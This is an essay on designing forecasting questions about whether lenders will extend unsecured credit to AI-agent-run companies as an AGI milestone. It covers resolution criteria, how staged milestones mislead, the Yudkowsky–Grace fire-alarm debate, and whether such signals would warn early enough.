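> By 31 December 2028, will at least three unrelated lenders each have lent $50,000 or more to a company where an AI agent decides purchases, prices and payments, with no human approving individual decisions? Each loan must be unsecured, last at least 12 months and be larger than the company's cash. No lender may have financial ties to the borrower, its owner or the AI's developer. No person or other company may be liable for the debt, except in cases of fraud. The borrower must make every payment due in the first 12 months. Three judges, named in advance, will read the contracts and announce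 the result by 31 March 2030. A loan whose contract they cannot read does not count.

This version still has a 2028 deadline for the loans, but nobody would know the answer for certain until 2030. It is also more likely than the first draft to cause disputes. If each of seven conditions has an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a dispute, the chance of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30 percent.

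A stricter question makes a Yes stronger evidence that AGI has arrived and a No weaker evidence that it has not. The table below starts from a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived. The probabilities in both rows are illustrative, and those in the first row are the earlier figures for a publicised loan.

| Draft | Probability of Yes with AGI | Probability of Yes without AGI | Estimate after Yes | Estimate after No |
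|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Final | 0.15 | 0.005 | 88% | 18% |

The final version will most likely settle as No, which would provide almost no information. It would be better to ask several versions at once. One might require a single independent lender and $5,000, another might add the year of payments, and the last might require all the conditions. If the easier questions settled as Yes and the last as No, the obstacle would be among the conditions that only the last one included.

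### When people aim at a milestone

A milestone becomes weaker evidence once somebody wants to reach it for its own sake. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was present, and Yudkowsky joked that the others knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do anything that wasn't impossible enough.

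DeepMind would at least have had to build something, but an economic milestone can be easier to reach. A lender can stage a loan, and a state can pass a law, as Delaware may do partly to collect the fees. Critics have similarly called AI-run shops publicity stunts.

The first milestone reached can mislead even when nobody cheats. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out that people don't know in advance how much intelligence a task needs. The impressive-sounding tasks that machines do first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, because somebody has found a shortcut. By this reasoning, if ten economic milestones are proposed, the first to happen is probably the one that needed the least ability.

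A first success also becomes more likely as more people try, as in the earlier example of twenty companies applying for loans, even though more attempts don't raise the share that succeed.

Faking a high repayment rate also costs much more than faking a first loan. Suppose lenders make 200 loans of $50,000 to AI-run companies, and 60 percent would normally be repaid. A sponsor who wants to raise that to 90 percent has to cover 60 more loans, which costs $3 million. Staging a first loan costs at most $50,000, and the sponsor might get some of that back.

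AI forecasting provides an example of both kinds of evidence. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. This is a far larger multiple than Suleyman's test requires. The writer believed him, but the story doesn't show how many other founders started with $35 and lost it. Public contests such as the Metaculus Cup provide better evidence because they score the bad forecasts too. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans in these contests, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

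A lender can make its default rate misleadingly low by giving failing companies new loans to repay the old ones, or by lending only to agents with easy businesses, such as running vending machines in busy offices. The best protection is a public list that records every loan on the day the lender makes it. Lenders might refuse to keep one because it would show competitors which borrowers they trust.

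### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's main claim in the 2017 essay is that no sign short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky thinks each student was afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

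He gives several reasons why AGI won't have such an alarm. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is likely to think a breakthrough is further off than it is. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. And someone can always dismiss a feat by saying the task turned out to be easy.

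Katja Grace (2021), who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work this way. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. She thinks people who do leave a building often do so because a school or fire warden has told them to. In her view, concern about a danger usually grows gradually, as a few people speak up and make it easier for others to do the same. Worry about the ozone layer grew this way, without a single moment that convinced everyone.

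Grace's most useful point for drafting questions is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should trigger the siren and what everyone must do when it sounds. She recommends choosing measurable thresholds for AI before anyone has a stake in the result, and getting authorities to agree beforehand on the precautions. A commenter on a copy of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that this partly supports Yudkowsky, because if such alarms don't occur naturally and nobody has built one, people still lack a way to agree that it is time to act.

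So far the evidence fits both Yudkowsky's and Grace's predictions. Yudkowsky predicted that disagreement would last until the end, and in 2026 the head of Nvidia says AGI has arrived while the median LEAP expert expects it in 2050. Grace predicted gradual change, and LEAP found it in its panellists' ratings of how important AI would be by 2040. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

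Resolution criteria can settle whether a loan happened but not whether it means that AGI is near. People who set up a milestone as an alarm can avoid that argument by agreeing beforehand on how they will respond. For example, a bank regulator could announce now that once lenders have $1 billion in unsecured loans to AI-run companies, every such company must register a responsible human, whether or not anyone thinks AGI is near.

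### Would the warning come early enough?

Economic milestones would probably come too late to warn of AGI itself. The final credit question settles in early 2030. Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and their median time from then to the first superintelligence is 28 months, which gives January 2030. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while the judges are still reading the contracts. These medians are rough and inconsistent, since January 2030 is ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI. But if the interval could be as short as 28 months, a question that takes two years to settle would give little warning.

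The most capable systems may also affect AI companies long before they affect banks. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what would happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research. METR reports significant disagreement over whether this would quickly transform the economy. If it didn't, banks could still be refusing loans to AI-run shops when AI was already doing most AI research.

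A milestone inside AI companies might come earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called the Automated Coder in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an economic test because it depends on which of the two the company values more. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders have to infer the answer from other evidence, such as the length of the coding tasks AI can complete.

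Forecasts can also give a warning before a question settles. If the forecast for the strict credit question rose from 2 percent to 20 percent in a month, people could start investigating why. This doesn't work well when only 18 people have answered a question, but AI forecasters can now answer one in minutes. They could estimate every draft of the credit question each week, and the gap between the loosest and strictest drafts would show how much of the expected news was publicity.

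The value of such a loan as evidence depends mostly on how much more likely it would be if AGI had arrived, and AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions like this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think AI has improved since then but is still worse than the best humans, and they expect better measurements within a few months.
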